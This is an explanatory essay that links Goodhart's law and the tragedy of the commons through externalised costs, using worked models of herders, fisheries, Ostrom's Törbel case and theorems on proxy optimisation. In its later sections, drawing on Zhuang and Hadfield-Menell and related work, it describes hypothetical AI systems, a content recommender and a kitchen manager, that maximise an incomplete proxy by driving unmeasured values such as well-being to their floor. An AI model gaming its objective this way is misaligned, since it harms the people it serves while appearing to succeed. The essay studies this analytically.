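# Goodhart's Law and the Tragedy of the Commons: How Optimisers Push Costs Elsewhere

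## The two ideas and the pattern they share

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by people who each keep the gain from using it but bear only part of the damage. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to control things. The first idea came from writing on farmland and population, and the second from central banking. In both settings, someone often pushes an activity past the point where it does good on balance because part of the harm is missing from the calculation.

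### Cattle on a common

William Forster Lloyd, a professor of political economy at Oxford, lectured on population in 1832 and published the lectures the following year. He had noticed that common pasture, which many people had the right to graze, looked worse than the enclosed fields beside it. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* quotes his question: "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?"

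His answer depends on whose grass the extra animal eats. A farmer who adds cattle to a private field takes grass from the cattle already there, and if the field was already full, the farmer gains nothing. On a common, the new animals eat grass that would have fed everybody's cattle, so only a small part of the loss falls on the person who added them. Lloyd called the level of stocking at which a prudent owner stops adding animals the "point of saturation". He argued that private fields and commons both have such a point, but at different levels. If the owners of several fully stocked fields combined them into one common, the point would shift immediately, even though the amount of grass had not changed.

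*The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) recounts how Lloyd worked up to the pasture through simpler cases. In one, two people share a purse. Each bears half of whatever either spends, so each spends a shared guinea as readily as half a guinea of their own. With a great many partners, the motive to economise disappears. The cattle in the pasture stood for children. Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outrun the food supply, had blamed large families on passion overcoming reason. In Lloyd's account, people can reason well and mean no harm but still have too many children, because most of the cost of one more person looking for work falls on other families.

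The name came much later. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to picture "a pasture open to all" on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as possible. War, poaching and disease may hold the numbers down for centuries, but once peace and health arrive, the herdsmen's pursuit of gain ruins the land. Garrett Hardin was a biologist, and he too was mainly writing about births. Banner counts only five short paragraphs on the commons in an essay arguing for population control. Banner also suspects that Hardin's most important contribution was the name, since the mechanism was already well known. Aristotle had remarked that people take least care of what they hold in common, and in 1652 the farming writer Walter Blith reckoned that a pasture worth £300 in common would be worth nearly £1,000 enclosed.

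Blith was campaigning for enclosure, so his figures deserve some suspicion. Defenders of the common fields replied that the fields had never been open to all, since established norms governed who could graze what. Hardin eventually conceded something similar, saying he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. Much of the argument depends on the commons being "open to all".

### A remark about money

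The British economist Charles Goodhart presented his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law.

Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Economists can count money in several ways (notes and coins alone, or with various kinds of bank deposit), and each total is called a "monetary aggregate". Each country tended to target the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice, reposted on a central banking blog, grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust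 of those years would explain some of this. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. He generalised this into the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The evidence was thin, drawn from a handful of countries over a few turbulent years, and Goodhart never pretended otherwise. The entry describes the remark as humorous and based on limited observation, without any deeper analysis. In Radix UK's *Big data*, he complains mildly of being better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles. The entry does offer a reason why the pattern might be general. People whose behaviour a target is meant to control have an incentive to change that behaviour to meet it. The authorities want to announce a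 success, so they may look away when they notice others manipulating the figures.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law at about the same time or somewhat earlier. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples came from research on American police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers did not record complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure misleading. Others also undermined justice by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional burglaries, apparently including some the burglars had not committed.

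Most people now quote a third wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, restating a point by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

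These versions make different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship that stops holding, and Strathern's is about a measure that stops being a good one. Either could be true without causing any harm beyond the loss of a useful number. Only Campbell's explicitly adds that the thing being measured gets worse, which brings Goodhart's law close to the tragedy of the commons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, warn that later writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They study cases where a metric is used so heavily that optimising it further becomes ineffective or harmful, and they distinguish several mechanisms that can cause this, some of which have no counterpart in the tragedy of the commons.

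### Who wants what, and who pays

Campbell discussed a school experiment that supplies most of the terms needed to compare the two ideas. In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

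Each contractor here is an optimiser, meaning a person, firm or AI system that chooses actions to raise some quantity as far as it can. The school authorities are the principal, the body on whose behalf the optimiser acts. The true objective is what the authorities and parents wanted, a better education for the children, whether or not anyone can measure it. The test score is the proxy, a measurable stand-in that the optimiser is ordered to raise or rewarded for raising. An unmeasured attribute is anything the principal values that the proxy leaves out, such as an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

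Lloyd's herder is also an optimiser, but has no principal. The herder wants a profitable herd and pursues that goal directly rather than through a proxy. The trouble arises because other people's cattle need the same grass.

Economists call that trouble an externality. Arthur Pigou gave the first systematic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), though Banner notes that he apparently never used the word. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the idea with chlordecone, a pesticide that banana growers used in Guadeloupe and Martinique. Rain washed it into the rivers and down to the coast, where it contaminated prawn farms and lobster fisheries, destroyed the livelihoods of fishing communities and made people ill. For the growers it was a cheap and legal way to kill weevils, and the price they paid for it did not include the harm.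 The United States prohibited the chemical in 1976. France prohibited it in 1990 but exempted the banana growers until 1993.

An externalised cost here means a cost of an action that does not count in the objective of whoever chooses the action. This definition is a little wider than the usual one in economics, which covers costs that fall on other people, as the growers' cost did. It also includes costs that fall on the optimiser's own principal in ways that the proxy does not record. Some of the resemblance between the two ideas therefore comes from the choice of definition.

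### Where the optimiser stops

Suppose an optimiser chooses an amount x of some activity. It gains b(x), after subtracting the costs it counts, such as its own labour. The activity also causes a cost e(x) that the optimiser does not count. The gain from a little more activity is b′(x), and the added uncounted cost is e′(x).

The optimiser carries on for as long as more activity brings more gain, and stops where

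b′(x) = 0.

Total value is b(x) − e(x). It rises only while the additional gain exceeds the additional uncounted cost, so it peaks where

b′(x) = e′(x).

If the gains diminish as x grows, and each further unit does some uncounted harm, the optimiser overshoots, meaning it goes past the peak before stopping.

Take b(x) = 12x − x² and e(x) = 8x. Then b′(x) = 12 − 2x and e′(x) = 8. Total value is highest where 12 − 2x = 8, which gives x = 2. The optimiser continues until 12 − 2x = 0, which gives x = 6.

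| Activity x | Counted gain b | Uncounted cost e | Total b − e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | −12 |

At x = 2 the activity's total value is 4. At x = 6 it is −12, so everyone together would have been better off if the activity had never begun. The final step, from 5 to 6, is the most wasteful because it gains the optimiser 1 and causes a loss of 8 elsewhere.

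Any positive uncounted cost at the margin is enough to cause overshoot, but whether the outcome is worse than nothing depends on the size of that cost. If the uncounted cost were 4 per unit, total value would peak at 16, when x = 4. The optimiser would still go to 6 and leave a total of 12, which is below the best outcome but much better than zero. With this b, the optimiser's choice does net harm only when the uncounted cost exceeds 6 per unit.

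Now let x be the number of cattle that one herder puts on a common. The herder's profit is b, and it levels off because the herder's animals increasingly crowd one another. Each animal also eats grass worth 8 to the other herders. With two cattle, the herder makes 20 and the neighbours lose 16. With six, the herder makes 36 and the neighbours lose 48. (On a real common the neighbours would be adding cattle as well, and a full model has to let everyone choose at once.)

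The same figures fit a tutor whose pay depends on test scores. Let x be the hours a week that the tutor spends drilling pupils on test questions, and let b be what the higher scores are worth to the school. Drilling takes time from writing, experiments and reading, which the test does not cover, and the school loses 8 for each hour taken from them. The tutor drills for six hours, after which more drilling no longer raises scores. By then the school has gained 36 from higher scores and lost 48 from the missed work. After the second hour, the proxy (the scores) keeps rising while the true objective (the net value to the school) falls, which is over-optimisation. A head teacher who looked only at the scores would see their value rise from 20 at two hours to 32 at four and 36 at six, and would have no reason to worry.

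One table fits both stories because anyone who maximises one part of a sum and ignores the rest will satisfy b′ = 0 where b′ = e′ would have been better, whatever their reason for ignoring the rest. The herder may know exactly what six cattle do to the neighbours' grass and carry on because the neighbours bear the loss. The school bears its own loss and would gladly prevent it, but pays for the wrong thing because it has no measure of the right one. The shared condition shows that the two failures have a similar form, but does not yet show that they have the same causes or that a cure for one would work on the other.

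## How many users overrun a shared resource

When one herder adds cattle to a common, the neighbours have reason to change their own herds, and those changes affect what the first herder should do next. Working out the result takes a little game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Hardin told his story in words, but the University of Ottawa lecture notes *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory* present a two-herder game, which draws on later work by the economists Steven Cheung, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal and extends easily to any number of herders.

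### From one herder to eleven

Suppose a pasture holds X animals, and each yields 120 − X a year in milk and meat. A lone animal would yield 119, but with 120 animals the grass is so thin that none yields anything. The pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to fence off and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Each of n herders chooses how many animals to keep, aiming for the largest possible yield from their own herd. For now, keeping an animal costs nothing.

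Take a herder who has x animals. One more animal brings in about 120 − X. It also lowers the yield of every animal on the pasture by 1, so the herder loses x on the animals already in the herd. The herder keeps adding animals until the gain only just covers that loss:

120 − X = x.

Every herder faces the same condition, so they all keep the same number, X/n. Putting X/n in place of x gives

X = 120n/(n + 1).

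This herd is an equilibrium, meaning that no optimiser gains by changing its choice alone. With two herders, each keeps 40 animals and earns 1,600. A herder who went up to 41 would earn 41 × 39 = 1,599, and one who went down to 39 would earn 39 × 41 = 1,599.

| Herders | Animals each | Total herd | Yield per animal | Total yield | Yield per herder | Yield per herder if the total herd were 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
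| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 720 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 | 100 | 327 |

The best total herd is 60, however many people share the pasture. An extra animal yields 120 − X but takes 1 from each of the X animals already there, so the group should stop adding animals when 120 − X = X. A sole owner bears all of that loss and stops at 60. When two herders share the pasture, each counts only half of the loss, and when eleven share it, each counts only an eleventh. Together, the eleven keep 83% more animals than the sole owner and get 69% less from them in total.

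Suppose two herders each keep 30 animals, the number that maximises their combined income, and each earns 1,800. If one increases to 45 animals, that herder earns 2,025 and the neighbour's income drops to 1,350. The neighbour's best reply is to keep 37.5 animals (allowing fractions), and the first herder's best reply to that is 41.25. If they keep adjusting this way, both herds approach 40 animals, and each herder earns 200 less than at the start.

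None of the herders makes a mistake. Each pursues exactly what they want, measures it correctly, and could work out the whole table in advance. If one of the eleven sees the problem and halves their herd from 10 to 5, the yield per animal rises from 10 to 15. That herder's income falls from 100 to 75, while each of the other ten gains 50, or 500 in total. A better forecast would not change that herder's choice, although it might persuade all eleven to look for an agreement.

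### When anyone may join

As the number of herders grows, the total yield in this model falls towards zero. The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon reached a similar result about fishing fourteen years before Hardin's essay. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income left after paying for the boats, the fuel and the crew's time.

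The pasture example shows why the rent disappears once we include the cost of keeping an animal, say 20 a year. A sole owner would keep 50 animals yielding 70 each, or 3,500 in all, which leaves a surplus of 2,500 after costs of 1,000. Under open access, anybody can bring animals, and newcomers keep arriving as long as an animal yields more than the 20 it costs. They stop at 100 animals, when total yield and total cost are both 2,000. The pasture then has twice as many animals but produces less than it did under the sole owner, and the surplus is gone.

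Newcomers compare the cost of an animal with the average yield, because a new animal earns as much as any other. At 100 animals, one more would earn its owner about 20 but take about 100 from the animals already there, so the total yield would fall. The herders need not be starving at this point, since they cover their costs, including what their time would have earned elsewhere. The missing 2,500 does not appear in anyone's accounts.

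Karpoff (2021) prefers Gordon's account to Hardin's, which he considers "conceptually flawed". Hardin attributed the problem to people acting freely in a world of limited capacity, so he emphasised coercion as the solution. Gordon and the economists who followed him focused more on who holds rights over the resource. The pasture example supports this focus, because only the number of people making separate decisions changes from row to row of the table, while the pasture's capacity and the herders' freedom and selfishness stay the same.

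### Crowding and depletion

In the model so far, the yield depends only on how many animals are on the pasture now. If half of them left, the rest would do better at once. This is crowding, which ends when the use ends, like a traffic jam. But grass and fish stocks also have to regrow, so taking too much this year leaves less to grow next year. In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) distinguished between the problems of dividing up the flow from a resource and looking after the stock that produces it.

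A small fishery shows how depletion works. Suppose a bay has room for 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of S tonnes grows in a year by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/1000).

Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the bay is nearly full. It peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. A fleet could take that much from that stock each year indefinitely. But if the fleet has already fished the stock down to 200 tonnes, growth is only 64 tonnes a year, and the same catch of 100 shrinks the stock further. Even if every boat stayed in port, the stock would need four years to get back above 500.

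Sharing also gives each user less reason to wait. At a stock of 200, a tonne of fish left in the water becomes about 1.24 tonnes a year later, which is an excellent return for a sole owner. But if ten equal boats fish the bay, the boat that left the tonne can expect to catch only about an eighth of a tonne, and the other nine will catch the rest.

Manuel Barange, who directs fisheries work at the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), told UN News (2025) that fishing is "extracting more than the interest the bank gives us". The FAO's latest figures, published in June 2026, class 37.6% of 2,665 fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Those stocks cover about 70% of the global total. The sustainable share fell from 64.5% to 62.4% in two years, but MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable seafood,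 notes that the FAO also changed its method, which may explain some of the fall.

The figure counts every stock equally, whatever its size. By volume, 72.6% of the landings that the FAO assessed came from sustainably fished stocks. Barange told Mongabay that valuable stocks such as tuna attract money for management, while managing cheap ones such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". The figure is also a poor measure of the kind of loss Gordon described, because a fleet can hold a stock at a healthy 500 tonnes and still waste the whole surplus on more boats and fuel than it needs. The total wild catch shows no sign of a worldwide collapse. According to the FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), it has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, which the FAO attributes partly to ecological limits and partly to good management of some stocks.

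Barange accepted that illegal fishing contributes to overfishing but called insufficient management a bigger problem. According to MSC, effectively managed fisheries tend to have healthy stocks and the rest do much worse, a difference the global figure does not show. The United States government tracks 522 stocks or groups of stocks. *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the number on the list has fallen from 23 to 15. That list covers stocks that boats are catching too fast, while the FAO counts stocks that are already too small, so the two shares are not comparable. These contrasts are evidence against the idea that sharing a resource is enough to destroy it, though they do not prove that management made the difference, since well-managed waters may also be easier to manage.

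### What the result depends on

Gordon's result holds only under open access. A closed group still overshoots, but the amount depends on its size, and two herders lose only 11% of what a sole owner would get. Ostrom also notes that closing the group changes the kind of game. Open access often resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by taking more whatever the others do. In a closed group, the best choice depends on what the others do. On the model pasture, a herder does best by subtracting the others' animals from 120 and keeping half that number. So when the others hold back, a selfish herder does best by adding animals.

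Overgrazing also depends on the herders having no way to enforce an agreement. If two herders promise to keep 30 animals each, both will be 200 better off than in equilibrium, but each can then gain another 225 by breaking the promise. A court or a fine could remove that temptation. So could the prospect of living beside the same neighbour for another thirty years, which a single-season model leaves out. People in laboratory experiments often show some restraint even without enforcement.

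Finally, each herder must bear only part of the damage. If eleven herders pooled all their milk and meat and divided it equally, each would want the total to be as large as possible, so they would all favour a herd of 60. This result depends on the assumption, in the first version of the model, that animals take no work to keep. If they did take work, each herder would do all the work on an extra animal for an eleventh of its yield, and the group might keep too few.

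### Is ruin inevitable?

Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) observed that Hardin's argument had become the most widely accepted explanation of why people overexploit resources they hold in common. Long before then, the economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had complained that their colleagues confused common property with unrestricted access. They pointed out that institutions based on common property had managed resources usefully since prehistory.

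Even after limiting his claim to the unmanaged commons, Hardin wrote in an article for Econlib that such a commons, in a world of limited wealth and unlimited desires, "inevitably ends in ruin". He argued that one person who is not an angel takes advantage of everyone else's restraint, and that some of the others, seeing that they are losing out, then stop restraining themselves.

Suppose five herders in the model keep 12 animals each. This herd of 60 gives the highest total income, 3,600, or 720 each. One herder then switches to 36 animals, the number that pays that herder best. That herder's income rises to 1,296, the others' incomes fall to 432 each, and the total drops 16% to 3,024. If the other four then also keep whatever number pays them best, the herd settles at 100 and the total falls to 2,000. Everybody ends up with 400, including the herder who started it. Most of the loss comes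 from the others' response, and by then they have seen what is happening and could do something besides copying it.

Users of a shared resource could make rules to govern it. Standard theory predicted that they would not, because rules benefit even those who did nothing to create them, so each person waits for somebody else to do the work. Policing the rules has the same problem. Ostrom looked for places where people had made and enforced rules anyway, and found them in mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and in irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

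Her first case, taken from the anthropologist Robert Netting, is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. The villagers privately owned their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows, and shared the high summer pasture (the alp), the forest and the waste land. On 1 February 1483 they signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the common pasture or timber, and the existing holders of those rights decided whom to admit.

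A regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed with hay during the winter, so a family could not buy more cattle in spring and fatten them on the shared pasture. A local official fined anyone who exceeded their quota and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. Checking was also easy. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together and made cheese from the milk, and the cows had to be counted anyway because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it had sent. In the forest, a forester marked the trees that were ready to cut, teams of households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decided who got which stack.

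The 1483 articles ended open access, and the fines helped enforce the agreement. But the cheese went to families in proportion to their cows, so an extra cow still benefited its owner at the neighbours' expense. On the model pasture, ten families with 6 animals each would earn 360 apiece. One that ignored the limit and sent 33 would earn 1,089. Ostrom found that fines in the long-lived cases she studied were surprisingly low, rarely more than a small fraction of what people could gain by breaking the rules, yet most people obeyed. She explained this by arguing that commitment and monitoring support each other. People keep to a rule more readily when they can see others doing so, and monitoring can also benefit the person who does it.

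Netting found that the land in Törbel had kept its productivity for centuries and that the villagers had improved the pasture by weeding and manuring it. Across Switzerland, four-fifths of alpine territory was in some form of common ownership when Ostrom wrote, with few reports of overuse. In Japan, thousands of villages once held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common. Margaret McKean, who studied them, had not found one that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

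Still, Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often villagers succeed. She also does not claim that the rules were the best possible. In Törbel, late marriage, frequent celibacy and emigration also helped before the nineteenth century by holding down the number of people who needed the land. This somewhat weakens the village as evidence against an essay about population. The cases do refute the claim that shared ownership must end in ruin. They do not refute Hardin's narrower claim about unmanaged commons, but that claim leaves open whether the users will go on leaving the resource unmanaged.

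Some Swiss alpine pastures were overused when several villages shared them without common rules. But users sometimes fail to manage a shared resource even with good rules. In Mawelle, a fishing village on the south coast of Sri Lanka and one of the failures that Ostrom examined, people fished with very large nets that crews hauled in from the beach. The villagers had a careful system of turns that gave every net a fair chance at the best places and times, but they had no effective limit on the number of nets. A new net gave its owners a place in the rotation even when it added almost nothing to the village's catch. The number of nets grew from a few dozen in the 1940s to more than a hundred by 1971, and each turn became worth less. The law did restrict entry, but outside politicians interfered with its enforcement.

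## How a single optimiser drains what its target leaves out

On the model pasture, a sole owner stops at 60 animals, for a total yield of 3,600. If the owner lived far away and paid a manager for each animal, the manager would have a reason to go on to 100, where the total yield is 2,000, or even to 120, where it is zero. The yield would fall even though nobody else uses the pasture, because the manager's pay depends on the number of animals and not on what each one yields.

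In the form of Goodhart's law closest to an externalised cost, the optimiser raises the proxy by using up something that the principal values but the proxy leaves out.

### When the harm begins

It is surprisingly hard to build a model in which pursuing a proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth took up Scott Garrabrant's question of how to formalise Goodhart's law. Random error in the proxy is usually not enough to make optimising harmful, because the option with the highest score still tends to be a good one. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimising can do harm when extreme errors are more likely than extreme merit.

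Wentworth uses an old story about Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. If a factory only decides how many machines to run, the number of nails is a good proxy for that value, because another machine just makes more nails of the same kind. But if the factory can also choose the mould, it can raise its count by making the nails smaller.

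Even then, harm may not follow at once. A factory that picked its mould at random is as likely to be making nails that are too big as too small. If its nails are too big to use, a smaller mould gives it more nails of a better size. But real factories rarely start from a random mould. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one thing without making anything else worse, so those changes soon run out. The sales and quality assurance departments argue about the changes that remain, because these improve one thing and worsen another.

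By then the factory is on its trade-off frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one valued attribute without lowering another. From there, the factory can raise the count only by reducing size or strength. Total value may still rise for a while, for instance if a perfectionist culture had kept the count too low. If the planners keep demanding more, the factory moves along the frontier past the point where total value is highest.

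In reply to a reader, Wentworth added that the proxy has to look good somewhere, or nobody would choose it. Away from the frontier, raising the count usually raises the value too, so the planners may see good results from a measure for years before it starts to do harm. How soon that happens depends on whether organisations really make every improvement that requires no trade-off. Some surely leave many such improvements unmade for a long time, and a crude target might help those organisations.

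### What the optimiser takes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved how far this process goes under certain assumptions. They describe the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The true objective, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Every attribute uses some of a limited resource, so some combinations are impossible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

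The principal gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The optimiser then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and raises the proxy as far as it can. The results do not depend on how it does this.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the process settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its floor. Suppose the optimiser has finished and one unmeasured attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the resource and leaves the proxy unchanged. The optimiser can then use the freed resource to increase a measured attribute, which raises the proxy, so it had not finished.

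The optimiser will give up a large amount of an unmeasured attribute for even a tiny increase in the proxy, because the proxy gives that attribute no weight. It uses up unmeasured attributes without counting the loss, much as a herder does with the neighbours' grass.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is their sum. User attention and interface space are limited, so the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

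To put numbers on this, suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares sum to exactly 100, so it is already on its trade-off frontier. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. (Zero is the natural floor here, because the model assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource, and a square starts to grow again below zero.) If the two measured attributes rise together, the system passes through these states:

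| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small cut in well-being raises revenue by about seven times as much, which is a good trade for the designers. When all four attributes are at 5, the exchange is one for one and the total is at its maximum, so over-optimisation begins there. By the time the measured attributes reach 7, a small cut in well-being raises revenue by only about a seventh as much, and the total is back at its starting value of 16. The optimiser still makes the trade, and its last step raises the proxy by 0.14 while lowering diversity and well-being by a combined 2.

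The outcome also depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If it counted only revenue, the system would end with a total of 10, all of it revenue. If it counted any three of the four attributes equally, each of those would end at about 5.8, for a total of 17.3, which is lower than in the best state but higher than at the start. So with a floor of zero, optimising an incomplete proxy may or may not do net harm.

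### How bad it can get

Theorem 2 concerns lower floors. It requires that, for any chosen level of the true objective, the states that are at least that good and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, form a compact set. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A large enough change in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

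Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that no incomplete proxy is safe if an attribute it leaves out can fall far enough. However terrible a level of the true objective we choose, the optimiser will eventually push the objective to that level or below if any one unmeasured attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof starts with all possible states where the true objective is at least some level, say −50. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser could raise the score further by lowering an unmeasured attribute a little and raising a measured one. Only a floor on the unmeasured attribute could prevent this, and there is none. Since the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy above the highest score in the set, the true objective must eventually fall below −50.

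They also proved the converse. If the set for some level stretches to infinity, they can construct an incomplete proxy that an optimiser can raise as far as possible while repeatedly returning to states at least that good.

The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example in which the outcome depends on how low beauty can fall. The principal values happiness, x, and beauty, y, and wants the largest possible sum. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.6. If beauty can't fall below zero, the optimiser ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimiser would push it there to raise happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32.

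One of Neth's two complaints about compactness is that it does not establish that any harm will occur. The example satisfies the condition, but if the floor is zero and the world starts with 2 of each attribute, optimising the proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25. If it starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the floor has to be low enough, so the proof stands and Neth's complaint is about how much the theorem explains.

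The other complaint is that compactness excludes too many cases. The condition cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than −10, for example, the set of states at least that good includes every possible state, even those in which some attribute has fallen without limit, so the set is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet a proxy can obviously do harm even when the worst outcome is only moderately bad.

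Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every state that is best for the true objective has at least one unmeasured attribute above its floor. Optimising the proxy drives every unmeasured attribute to its floor, so it cannot reach any such state. Under Actual Balance, some unmeasured attribute is above its floor at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy therefore leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

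The content system meets Minimal Balance, because its best state has 5 of each attribute. It does not meet Actual Balance, even though it ends up worse than it started. If only diversity or only well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could still total 17.3, which is above the starting total of 16. The system ends up worse because both fall to zero. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that every possible state with all the unmeasured attributes at their floors be worse than the start. The best such state here has a total of 14.1.

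Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The content system loses 5.9 compared with the best state and 1.9 compared with the start. The designers should use the larger figure to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. If they could find and optimise the true objective at a loss of less than 5.9, they should do so.

To motivate Minimal Balance, Neth asks readers to imagine the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents the settlement that suits some of them, while the rest have no representative. A reasonable settlement would surely leave the absent ones something. In this analogy, the unmeasured attributes closely resemble the neighbours on Lloyd's common, except that a single principal values them all and bears every loss.

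These results describe the state optimisation ends in, but not how long it takes to get there. A principal who stops early may be better off than at the start.

Listing every attribute does not remove the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute but give them the wrong relative weights. Suppose the designers of the content system include all four attributes but give revenue seven times the weight of each of the others. The system then ends with 9.7 for revenue and 1.4 for each of the rest. The total is 13.9, slightly worse than when the proxy left out two attributes. The proxy now counts lost well-being, but at only a seventh of the weight of revenue, when the two should count equally.

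Cross and colleagues proved that, for any point on the trade-off frontier, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to that point, so the worst case is as bad as the worst point on the frontier. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant's kitchen and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals. If the system trades the two off wrongly, it could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction at all. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

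### When the scarce resource is attention

Economists had already studied the problem in ordinary jobs, where workers divide their attention among several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect untested work, as in the tutor example, and preferred a fixed wage. Likewise, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of worse quality, or wear out the shared machines.

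In their model, how burdensome the worker finds the work depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes a renovation on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. Without any care, the job is worth nothing to the owner. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how they are divided between tasks.

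A contractor on a fixed fee will split the hours however the owner asks, but if there is any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor will put all of the hours into speed and the job will be worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the owner should pay only a fixed fee, even though speed can be measured and even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The response is so extreme because this contractor has no preference between the tasks. A real contractor may take pride in the work or want a good reference. Doing one task may also make the other easier. If teaching basic skills helps with teaching reasoning, a bonus for test scores may improve both, which strengthens the case for offering the bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility, since lowering an unmeasured attribute always frees resources for the measured ones.

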